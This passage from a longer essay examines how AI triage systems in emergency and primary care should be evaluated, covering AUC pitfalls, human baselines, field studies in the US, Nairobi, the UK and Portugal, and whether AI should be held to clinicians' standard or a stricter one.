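| High risk | 30 critically ill, 95 others | 40 critically ill, 95 others |
| Medium risk | 20 critically ill, 285 others | 0 critically ill, 285 others |
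| Low risk | 0 critically ill, 570 others | 10 critically ill, 570 others |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Missed if only the high-risk group is urgent | 20 | 10 |
| Missed if the medium-risk group is urgent too | 0 | 10 |

System A has the better AUC because it never puts a critically ill patient in the lowest-risk group. But if the department can treat only the high-risk group urgently, A misses twice as many critically ill patients as B, with the same 95 false alarms. A is safer only if the department can also treat the medium-risk group urgently, which raises the false alarms to 380.

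Ashour and colleagues make the same general point. By modelling studies that reported results at a particular threshold, they estimate that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. If 5% of those visits involved critical illness, the reduction in missed cases would raise sensitivity by about 2 to 8 percentage points. Even at the least favourable ends of both ranges, the hospital would get 10 extra false alarms for each additional case it caught, a trade-off that many doctors would accept.

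However, those numbers come from modelling, and no hospital has observed them. Where a study didn't report how common critical illness was, the reviewers assumed a figure, usually between 5% and 10%. Some of the studies they used in the modelling were about sepsis, children or ordinary hospital admission, which is a much milder outcome than critical illness. The reviewers checked 14 prediction studies for bias and rated only one as low risk overall.

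Very high scores deserve particular suspicion. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of 14 studies, found AUCs from 0.642 to 0.991. The review suggests that the top score, from a study of children, may reflect overfitting, where a program learns quirks of its training data, or data leakage, where it has information it shouldn't have. The upper end of the range that Ashour and colleagues give for children comes from the same study.

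### Making the human baseline too weak or too strong

Researchers can make an AI look better or worse by choosing whom to compare it with and how those people work. Published guidance on human baselines comes mostly from outside medicine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers report how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's.

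Developers often leave out human baselines or details of how they were measured. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on tests of AI models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

The number of clinicians matters as much as the number of cases. In the Boston study, the two internists differed by five percentage points at triage and nine at each of the later stages. Testing them on 7,600 patients instead of 76 would have measured their performance very precisely but revealed little about other doctors.

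The training of the people in the human baseline also matters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That makes sense for a test of general ability, but it sets a low standard for triage. On the 48 vignettes, laypeople with internet access scored 74% and physicians 91%, so a model that scored 85% would do better than a baseline of laypeople but worse than one of physicians.

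Combining people's answers can raise the bar just as much. Suppose three doctors each recognise 80% of emergencies, and their mistakes are independent:

- one doctor alone recognises 80%
- a majority of the three recognises 90%
- at least one of the three recognises 99%

Real doctors tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the gains would be smaller. But a panel's verdict is still a tougher standard than the judgment of the one doctor a patient is likely to see. In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, a committee of clinicians used national guidelines to agree on the right answers. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show how well one clinician would triage a real patient.

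The conditions under which clinicians are tested can raise or lower the baseline. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, people and AI should have the same instructions, answer format and tools. *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, an early test of ChatGPT, shows how easily these can differ. Researchers gave ChatGPT Semigran's 45 vignettes. When its advice was unclear, they asked how soon the patient should get care and then whether to go to the emergency department. For a woman with worsening asthma, ChatGPT recommended emergency care if she had difficulty breathing and an appointment within 24 to 48 hours if her symptoms were milder. The researchers marked this as correct because the woman in the vignette was short of breath. A doctor who had to tick one box would not have been asked follow-up questions and could not have given both answers.

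Tools also affect physicians' scores. On the five management cases later used to test o1-preview, physicians scored 34% with ordinary resources and 41% when they could also use GPT-4. Time probably matters less than one might expect, since telling doctors to hurry made little difference in most experiments on diagnostic reasoning. Tedium might matter more, since each Boston internist had to write more than 200 lists of diagnoses that would never affect a patient.

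Identical conditions can still be unfair to clinicians, because a written record suits a language model better than it suits a doctor. At work, the doctor could watch the dizzy woman try to walk, or ask her again when the headache began. Fraser and colleagues expected doctors who examined their patients to be more accurate than doctors who only read the symptom reports. A text-only test is a reasonable way to compare reasoning, but a hospital that wants to know whether AI would do better than its staff also needs to score the conclusions staff reached after seeing patients. The Boston records contained the emergency team's notes, so researchers could have scored that team's diagnoses alongside those of o1 and the internists.

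The choice of cases can determine the result of a comparison. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on real cases that had been reported to the authorities because the original triage was wrong. The symptom checker chose the right level for 91% of them, which is a useful result because these cases badly needed a second check. But the original staff had, by definition, got every case wrong. If two equally good nurses each make mistakes in 10% of cases, independently of each other, either of them would get 90% right on the other's mistakes. Finding out whether the symptom checker was better than the staff would also require testing it on cases that the staff got right.

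## Studies of AI triage in use by nurses, clinics and patients

Researchers test AI triage by giving the AI a complete case and scoring its answer, but in practice someone has to supply the facts and decide what to do with the answer. A woman who wakes up dizzy might tell a chatbot that she slept badly but not mention her slurred speech, because she hasn't noticed it. Even if the chatbot tells her to go to hospital, she might wait to see if she feels better.

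Suppose 100 people with an emergency consult a chatbot. Eighty mention the symptom that matters, the chatbot gives 90% of those 80 the right advice, and three-quarters of the people who get that advice act on it:

100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 54

This chatbot would score 90% on a test with complete cases, but only 54 of the 100 people act on correct advice. Some of the other 46 will go to hospital anyway, since people can ignore reassurance as well as warnings. The result therefore depends on both the person and the system, including when the user is a nurse or a doctor.

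### Nurses in three US emergency departments

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, studied a tool that suggests an Emergency Severity Index level to triage nurses. The tool is a conventional prediction program fitted to each hospital's data, not a chatbot. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to predict the risk of critical illness (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission. It converts those risks into a suggested level with a short explanation, and the nurse then makes the decision.

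The researchers compared the six months before each department adopted the tool with the six months after, a total of 174,648 visits.

| Level the nurse chose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the paper, nurses with the tool recognised a larger share of the patients who turned out to need critical care. Nurses can usually do this by rating more people as urgent, as the comparison between Boston and California showed. But the number of patients rated at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, so the nurses seem to have become better at telling which patients needed critical care.

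The median stay in the departments also fell, from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. According to the news report, the wait before critical care fell by more than two hours.

The weakness is the before-and-after design. The rollout began in May 2021, so the first department's "before" period was a pandemic winter and its "after" period was a summer and autumn. If people with minor problems had been avoiding hospitals and then came back, levels 4 and 5 would have grown even if the tool had no effect. Their return alone couldn't have raised the share of critically ill patients whom nurses recognised, but the critically ill patients may also have differed between the two periods. Data from similar departments without the tool over the same months would have helped to show whether the tool caused the changes.

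Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Those who agreed often generally did better than the tool alone, and those who agreed less often did worse. The researchers accept that the first group may simply have been better nurses. Two accurate judges will agree often even if neither sees the other's answer, so the comparison doesn't show that nurses should follow the advice more. Hiding the tool's suggestion for a random half of patients would show how much it helps.

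Adding nurses' predictions to a model's may not always help. At Mount Sinai, combining nurses' and a model's predictions of who would be admitted was no better than using the model alone, according to a summary by epocrates.

The researchers did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so their study, like the Californian audit, could not detect emergencies that the whole department missed. This is a serious gap because 12,000 more patients were at the two lowest levels. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, describes the effect of these tools on clinical outcomes as poorly defined.

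Hospitals may adopt the tools anyway. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer, calculate that a crowded department could pay up to $66 per visit for a tool that made it 5% more efficient and still break even. With a different way of counting costs, the limit is $4.69. The calculation is based on how many patients a department can treat, so a tool could pay for itself without helping staff catch more emergencies.

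### Checking clinicians' notes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from Penda and OpenAI, describes AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check these clinicians' notes as they type. A green mark means the tool has no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but she does not have to act on it.

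From January to April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in 15 clinics had the tool, and they and their colleagues saw nearly 40,000 patients. Independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then reviewed the notes from a sample of visits. The researchers report that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and prevented one in every 18.1 visits, which implies an error rate without it of

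(1 ÷ 18.1) ÷ 0.16 ≈ 35%

The same calculation gives the other rates:

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% |

Few of these errors were missed emergencies, and many were unsuitable medicines or missing advice. The closest measure of missed emergencies is how often clinicians failed to escalate care when necessary, which was 11.1% without the tool and 10.7% with it. Missing referrals fell from 14.5% to 12.6%, which could also be due to chance.

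The reviewers could judge only what the clinicians had written down, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. A clinician who had always listened to patients' chests but only now recorded it would seem to have improved. Fuller notes probably explain some of the fall in history and examination errors, but they explain the fall in unsuitable medicines less convincingly. Agreement between reviewers was also low (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

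The study is most informative about how people use such a tool. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning in both groups, even though only one group could see the warnings. In the first month, the reduction in diagnostic errors was only 6% and could have been due to chance. Penda kept the same underlying model throughout, but made the software faster, coached its clinicians and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning then fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

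Two patients died in cases that staff reported as safety concerns. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. The clinician did not have access to the tool, which was running in the background and produced several red warnings that nobody saw. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. That clinician had the tool, which repeatedly recommended oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing, but warnings weren't appearing reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Both cases would have counted as successes for the AI in a test against an answer key.

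Patients did about equally well in the two groups. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinician did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who reviewed the notes.

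### A randomised trial of the same tool

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) seen with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) seen without it.

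After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, presumably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, for instance, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The tool may have helped a little, but the trial doesn't show that it did.

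Clinicians again wrote better notes with the tool, and reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. In both studies, the tool improved what clinicians recorded, but neither study showed that patients recovered better.

One reason may be that clinicians often didn't follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28% of the time. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool.

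The trial provides little evidence about emergencies. Agweyu and colleagues excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral on arrival, which was sensible but left only the less obvious emergencies. The main analysis included 31 deaths or hospital admissions, 14 with the tool and 17 without. Detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

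Some mistakes also take longer than two weeks to show. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a suspicious heart sound in an infant and referred him to a specialist. The specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have missed it and sent him home. If she had, he might have seemed well 14 days later, and the trial would have recorded no failure.

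### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people who, unlike clinicians, mostly don't know which symptoms matter. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the person in the scenario should do, on a five-level scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

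| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. They were worse at naming a condition, and the control group's odds of getting it right were about 1.8 times theirs.

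In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out part of the scenario. The chatbot still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds or more of all conversations. But participants left about half of those conditions out of their answers, often because the chatbot had also suggested wrong ones and they couldn't tell which to believe. Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

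The loss was smaller for triage (about 12 percentage points) than for diagnosis (about 60), mainly because the models were mediocre at triage to begin with. Newer models are better and may ask more questions, so these scores are out of date. The participants were reading about somebody else's symptoms, and a person in pain might describe their own more fully or less coherently.

Simulated patients are not an adequate substitute for real ones. In one study, when a language model played the patient, the results were better than with people and did not predict where people would fail.

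*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* includes an experiment in which laypeople chose a level of care before and after using a tool. Their accuracy rose from about 53% to 65% with a symptom-assessment app but stayed at about 54% with a chatbot. The app may have helped because it asks a fixed series of questions, so users don't need to know which information is relevant.

These scores for unaided laypeople are much lower than the 74% on the vignettes that Sorich and colleagues reused, but that test had only two triage levels. None of these figures is the share of emergencies that people recognise.

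### An app in a Portuguese hospital network

Cotte and colleagues (2026), in *NEJM AI*, studied whether Ada, a symptom-assessment app of this kind, changed where people went for care. The app's maker, Ada Health, reports that 1,470 adults took part through the patient app of CUF, a Portuguese hospital network, where they could also book appointments. Before and after using Ada, participants reported what they planned to do. The researchers then checked health records to see what they actually did, and blinded physicians rated the care.

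Checking records improves on many earlier studies, which recorded only what people said they intended to do. The main result in Ada Health's marketing page, *Care utilization*, is that 38.5% of people who had planned to visit an emergency department chose less urgent care after using the app.

That figure can't show whether the change was safe. Suppose 100 people plan to go to an emergency department, 10 of them need to, and an app redirects 38 of the 100. The app has prevented 38 unnecessary visits if none of those 38 has an emergency, but it may have caused a death if they include four of the 10. The physicians' ratings therefore matter much more than the number of people who changed their plans.

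The study also had no comparison group without the app. Some people who plan to go to hospital feel better an hour later and stay at home, whatever an app tells them. Ada Health's *Information for ESSENCE study participants* describes the study as a partnership between Ada and CUF, and Cotte advises the company, so the makers of the product helped to evaluate it.

People in other settings seem less willing to change their minds. In *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, 86% of 494 patients in a British GP's waiting room said using Ada would not have changed their decision. Sixty-three would have chosen less urgent care, and six would have gone to an emergency department instead of the GP. However, most had little reason to reconsider because they had already made the trip.

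### What users would otherwise have done

A hospital can compare an AI with its own nurses. Someone using a consumer tool at home at night has no nurse, so the tool should be compared with what that person would have done without it.

A tool can be more accurate than its users and still make their decisions worse. Suppose 100 people have an emergency, 70 of them would go to hospital unaided, and the tool recognises 80% of emergencies in both groups. It wrongly reassures 14 of the 70 and correctly warns 24 of the other 30. If everybody follows its advice, 80 people go to hospital, which is 10 more than before. But if all 14 accept the reassurance and only six of the 24 heed the warning, the total is

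70 − 14 + 6 = 62

Eight more people with emergencies then stay at home than would have without the tool. Researchers can't work this out from the tool's accuracy alone, because it also depends on how people respond to each kind of advice and whether the tool is wrong in the same cases as its users.

The simplest way to find out is to ask people what they plan to do before they see the advice. A *Physician post-consultation Questionnaire* from research on Ada comes with a question like this for patients, with options ranging from managing at home to seeking emergency care. After the consultation, the doctor records which kind of care would have been most reasonable. This assessment isn't available for patients who follow advice to stay at home, because they never have the consultation.

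Randomising people to use a tool or not is better, because it accounts for those who would have changed their minds anyway. Bean and colleagues did this with written cases, where the researchers know the right answer and nobody can come to harm. Doing it with ill people is harder, and where researchers recruit them matters. *Examining the impact of a symptom assessment application on patient-physician interaction* is the plan for a randomised trial of Ada in patients already waiting in emergency departments. That suits a study of how the app affects their conversation with the doctor, but it can't show whether an app would have kept them at home.

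A trial could test whether an AI triage tool gets more emergencies to hospital by offering it to a random half of the people who contact an advice line or open a health insurer's app, and following all of them. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of emergencies that reach hospital takes about 290 emergencies in each group. If 1 in 100 users has an emergency, the trial would need about 58,000 people in total. Where randomising individuals is impractical, a health service could introduce the tool to regions in random order and compare regions that have it with those still waiting.

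The most important missing evidence is what happens to people after a tool tells them to stay at home. If the dizzy woman takes that advice and recovers, nobody learns whether she had a small stroke, and if she collapses, the hospital that admits her may never find out that a chatbot advised her. *Appropriateness and Utility of a Clinical Decision Support System*, another evaluation at CUF, describes the real-world evidence on the safety of such tools as limited and inconsistent.

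Researchers could collect this evidence. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues lost touch with only 90 of about 9,700 patients over 14 days. Researchers studying a consumer tool would need permission to phone users and to link their conversations to hospital and death records. They would also need to include people who closed the app before it gave any advice, since some may have been too ill to finish.

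## What standard AI triage should be held to

Suppose an emergency department sees 10,000 patients, 200 of them critically ill. Its triage nurses recognise 66% of the 200, the rate in the Californian audit, and miss 68. An AI given the same patients recognises 80% of the 200 and misses 40. All of these numbers are invented except the 66%.

The AI misses one critically ill patient in five, but it misses 28 fewer than the nurses do. A newspaper could accurately report that AI misses a fifth of emergencies or that AI beats triage nurses, depending on whether it compared the AI with perfect triage or with the nurses.

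Both headlines leave out false alarms. If the AI also over-triages 10 percentage points more of the other 9,800 patients, 980 extra people move up the queue. That is 35 for each additional critically ill patient it recognises, compared with 10 in the least favourable estimate by Ashour and colleagues. Over-triaging those 980 people costs money, and it also makes the 40 critically ill patients whom the AI missed wait behind them.

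The 28 is also a net figure. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the nurses', it recognises about 54 of the 68 patients they miss, but it misses about 26 the nurses would have recognised. Replacing the nurses with the AI would help more people than it harmed, but those 26 would be worse off.

### When the AI can only raise a nurse's rating

The hospital could protect the 26 by letting the AI raise a nurse's rating but never lower it. A critically ill patient then goes unrecognised only if the nurse and the AI both miss the danger. If their errors are independent, that happens to

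200 × 0.34 × 0.20 ≈ 14 patients

But if the nurse also misses every patient the AI misses, the AI catches only 28 of the 68 patients the nurse missed, and the other 40 go unrecognised. The AI's sensitivity is 80% in both cases, so the hospital can't learn which result to expect by testing the AI alone.

Independent errors are less welcome when they are false alarms. In California, nurses gave level 1 or 2 to about 17% of patients who turned out not to need critical treatment. Suppose the imaginary nurses do the same, and the AI does it for 27%:

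| | Critically ill patients missed | Other patients rated urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 68 | 1,666 |
| AI alone | 40 | 2,646 |
| AI can only raise ratings, independent errors | 14 | about 3,860 |
| AI can only raise ratings, errors overlap as much as possible | 40 | 2,646 |

When the errors are independent, the department misses the fewest critically ill patients but treats nearly four in ten of the others as urgent. If it doesn't have the staff for that, some of the patients it has rated correctly will still wait too long.

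Nurses may also become less careful when they know that an AI is checking them. If their sensitivity fell to 50%, the number of emergencies missed would rise from 14 to 20, assuming independent errors. As long as staff always acted on the AI's upgrades, the number could never exceed the 40 that the AI misses on its own. But in the Nairobi trial, clinicians ignored nearly a quarter of the red warnings.

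A second opinion that can raise or lower a rating may make a correct one wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct first answer, so bad advice doesn't easily explain those changes.

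*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* therefore argues that researchers should compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't. A commentary in *Science* by Flinders University researchers, described in The Medical Republic's *AI probably not ready for wider deployment in healthcare*, proposes also testing the AI by itself, which is closer to how people use a consumer chatbot.

### The argument for comparing AI with actual care

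Rowe (2026) argues in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* that people who reject AI advice because it might be wrong are applying a standard no health service could meet. GPs misdiagnose people, but nobody tells patients to avoid GPs for that reason. Rowe thinks the fair comparison is with the care patients actually get, including the delays.

In the imaginary department, rejecting the AI because it misses 40 patients would mean keeping a system that misses 68. Some of the extra 28 could die as a result, but probably not most, because seriously ill patients whom nurses in California under-triaged waited only 8 minutes longer on average.

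Rowe puts the diagnostic error rate in primary care at 10–15%, two or three times the rates that researchers found in American and English records. The argument still works for any human error rate that the AI can beat. Rowe's claim that humans and AI make complementary errors matters more, because whether a second check leaves 14 patients unrecognised or 40 depends on it. Rowe cites a Danish paper for this claim, but that paper only covers whether people would tolerate an AI that made mistakes as often as humans do, but different ones.

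Rowe's case also rests on access. One in seven people in the UK use a chatbot for health advice instead of seeing a GP, and a quarter of those do so because of waiting times. Rowe says that for them, the alternative to the chatbot is no access at all.

That describes about 4% of the population. The other three-quarters of those chatbot users gave different reasons, and many could presumably have seen a GP. Rowe also reports that one in five people who used AI for health advice decided against seeing a professional because of what the chatbot told them. Rowe sensibly takes this as a reason to improve the advice, but it also means the chatbot sometimes replaces a clinician. And a long wait for a GP doesn't prevent someone having a stroke from calling an ambulance, if they realise they need one.

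Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* that low cost and speed can sometimes justify using an AI that is less accurate than a human. Suppose the nurses on an advice line recognise 90% of emergencies, but a fifth of callers give up before anyone answers. The line then recognises 72% of the emergencies among people who ring it. A chatbot that recognises 80% but answers at once would catch more of them.

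Mainz and colleagues attach conditions to this. The money saved must produce a larger medical benefit elsewhere, and on some moral views it is wrong to let a few people die to spare many others a minor illness. A hospital that accepted more missed strokes to pay for quicker treatment of sprained ankles would not meet these conditions.

They define accuracy as the share of all predictions that are correct. By that measure, given the false alarms in the table, the nurses score about 82.7% and the AI about 73.1%, even though the AI misses fewer critically ill people.

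One proposed standard is to compare an AI with the best clinician who is reasonably available. Comparing it with the country's top diagnostician would be unfair, because that person can't see every patient. But a hospital shouldn't be able to justify a poor AI by comparing it with its worst doctor.

Some hospitals already compare AI with actual care. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, uses its current workflow as the benchmark for AI tools, according to the newsletter The Bandwidth. Researchers make this comparison less often. Of the 20 studies reviewed in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, eight compared the AI only with a reference standard and two compared it with standard care.

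General practice has even less evidence. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 22 studies of AI triage. Nineteen used data from hospital patients, and the three in primary care used vignettes or interviews rather than data from real patients. Yet patients in England sent GPs 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, three times as many as two years earlier. A practice that used AI to sort these requests could not yet look up how often such systems miss emergencies compared with its receptionists or GPs.

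### One flaw repeated across millions of users

A chatbot that consistently misjudges dizziness affects everyone who asks it about dizziness, whereas a nurse who makes the same mistake affects only the patients she sees. Two women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* made this point about breast screening. They thought an AI's systematic errors could be catastrophic, while one radiologist who missed a few cancers in a day would do limited damage.

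In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 answers from four chatbots and found 5% to 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The paper suggests that millions of patients could be receiving unsafe advice.

The number of patients an AI triages doesn't by itself justify demanding a lower error rate from it than from clinicians. If a thousand nurses each miss 34% of emergencies, their patients are in as much danger as those of a single AI that misses 34%. Human errors also add up to millions, but they are spread among so many people that the pattern is easy to miss.

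But repeated errors do matter in other ways. A patient who doubts one nurse can ask another. If two nurses each miss 34% of emergencies independently, both will miss about 12%, while an AI that gives everyone the same answer every time will miss 20% however often they ask. So the AI is better than one nurse but worse than two. (Real nurses share some blind spots, and chatbots don't always repeat themselves.)

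Repeated errors can also affect one group of people more than others. Suppose the AI recognises 84% of 160 critically ill patients who describe their symptoms in fluent English, and 64% of the 40 who don't. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%, but the second group would be slightly better off with the nurses. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest reviewing a model whenever its sensitivity differs by more than five percentage points between groups. The 20-point gap here would trigger a review, but such gaps can be hard to measure in small groups, because five percentage points in a group of 40 is only two patients.

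A developer can fix a flaw in an AI triage system for all its users at once. Under-triage rates varied threefold between the Californian hospitals, and a software update can't fix those differences. But an update can also introduce a new flaw everywhere at once. That risk is a good reason to release new versions gradually and check results for each group of patients, but a weaker reason to reject an AI that misses fewer patients than nurses do in every group.

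### Mistakes that clinicians don't make

AI can match clinicians' average score while making worse mistakes. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians and 11 models sorted 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk. Five models equalled or beat the clinicians' pooled score, but several models confused the lowest risk level with the highest, which none of the clinicians did.

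The clinicians were an uneven baseline. Their individual agreement with the answer key ranged from 0.15 to 0.93 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Still, an average score can hide the difference between errors of one triage level and errors of two, which are much worse for patients.

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) warns that measures designed to assess medical students may not expose an AI's critical safety failures. An examiner who watches a student take a good history can assume a lot about what else the student knows. The same assumption may be wrong for an AI, which can handle a difficult diagnosis and then miss something obvious to anyone in the room.

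Researchers can deal with part of this by counting severe errors separately, so that sending a stroke patient home counts as a worse error than choosing level 3 instead of level 2. They should do the same for clinicians, since nurses in California assigned level 4 to some patients whose strokes needed clot-dissolving drugs. But a separate count includes only failures that appear in the test, and nobody can list in advance all the strange ones that might appear in use.

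Unfamiliar mistakes are less of a problem if the AI works alongside a nurse. If the AI fails on different patients from the nurse, the number of emergencies missed falls to 14. But she may trust the AI when it makes a kind of mistake she has never seen a colleague make.

### No clinician to notice the mistake

A patient whom a nurse rates too low is still in a building full of medical staff. If they notice in time that half of the 68 missed patients are getting worse, 34 remain unrecognised. A chatbot used by 200 similar people at home has no staff to correct it. If it misses 40 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, and it would need 83% to miss only 34.

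The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thinks that AI tools for patients may need stricter controls than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

One argument for a lower standard is that people using a chatbot at home would otherwise have no clinician to consult. Unaided laypeople recognise about two-thirds of emergencies in vignettes, so a tool that raised that share would help even if it did worse than a nurse. But that improvement doesn't help someone who was about to leave for the hospital until the chatbot wrongly reassured them.

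A consumer tool could reasonably be held to a stricter standard when it advises people to stay at home than when it advises them to seek care. Unnecessary visits crowd waiting rooms, but the patient at least sees someone who can correct the mistake.

### Who answers for a miss

If a nurse sends a woman with a stroke to the back of the queue, the hospital can investigate and the woman's family can sue. But if the nurse was following an AI's suggestion, the family may not know whether to blame the nurse, the hospital or the developer. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* says that medical AI spreads responsibility in this way.

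The parties disagree about the remedy. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that US provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. In Britain, 77% to 88% of respondents to an official consultation, depending on the group, thought the legal framework insufficient or full of gaps, according to *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson. Many clinicians also didn't know they could report problems with AI devices through the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting harm from medicines and devices.

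*Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* argues that an AI with 90% accuracy still harms a substantial number of people, and that high accuracy isn't the same as clinical responsibility. A doctor with 90% accuracy harms just as many people, but the doctor has to explain the decision.

Clear legal responsibility is valuable, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a patient whose stroke was missed. Unclear responsibility is therefore mainly a reason to change the law, or to require a named person or company to answer for each tool before anyone uses it. It doesn't show that the AI should miss fewer patients than the nurses do. It still affects safety indirectly, because a developer who never has to pay for errors, or even hear about them, has less reason to fix them.

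Comparing averages won't settle an individual claim. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the mistake, which here means whether a nurse would have recognised the patient's emergency. The chance of that is 66% if the nurses' errors are independent of the AI's, but zero if nurses miss everyone the AI misses. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* describes judges' long-standing reluctance to use population statistics to decide what caused one person's injury, so even the right percentage might not be enough.

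Refusing to use AI may not protect a hospital from blame either. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* suggests that if AI diagnosis becomes normal, failing to use a good system could itself breach the duty of care.

### Whether clinicians are too low a target

Matching clinicians is not necessarily a high enough standard for AI triage. An AI that matched the nurses would leave 68 patients in every 200 unrecognised, and if it also matched their pattern of errors, it would under-triage Black patients more often than white ones. If an AI could do far better, approving one that only equals the nurses would waste a chance to reduce these errors.

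*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* summarises a bolder claim, made by Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla in *JAMA*. They argue that AI already equals or exceeds physicians on several core tasks, and that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. If they are right, matching physicians will soon be a low standard for AI triage.

Ranji thinks medicine's long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution. Hospitals have usually measured processes linked to good outcomes, hoping to improve those outcomes. The results can be disappointing, as in Nairobi, where better notes and plans didn't clearly make patients healthier.

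A hospital can still aim for higher sensitivity than its nurses achieve without requiring it before using an AI. If the imaginary department refused every AI with a sensitivity below 95%, it would miss 28 more patients in every 10,000 visits than it would with the 80% system. But it should keep looking after buying the 80% system, or it might still be using it long after better ones were available. Once a hospital uses an AI that outperforms its nurses, any replacement should have to outperform that AI.

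AI triage should also be compared with improving the hospital's human triage. About a fifth of the meaningful under-triage in California involved people at level 3 who needed concentrated sugar for low blood sugar. If the same share applied to the 68 missed patients, a quick blood sugar test at the door might find up to 14 of them, half as many as the AI, without moving 980 extra people up the queue. Some of those patients' blood sugar probably dropped only later, so the test would find fewer. Even so, adding a test like this could be a better first step than buying software.

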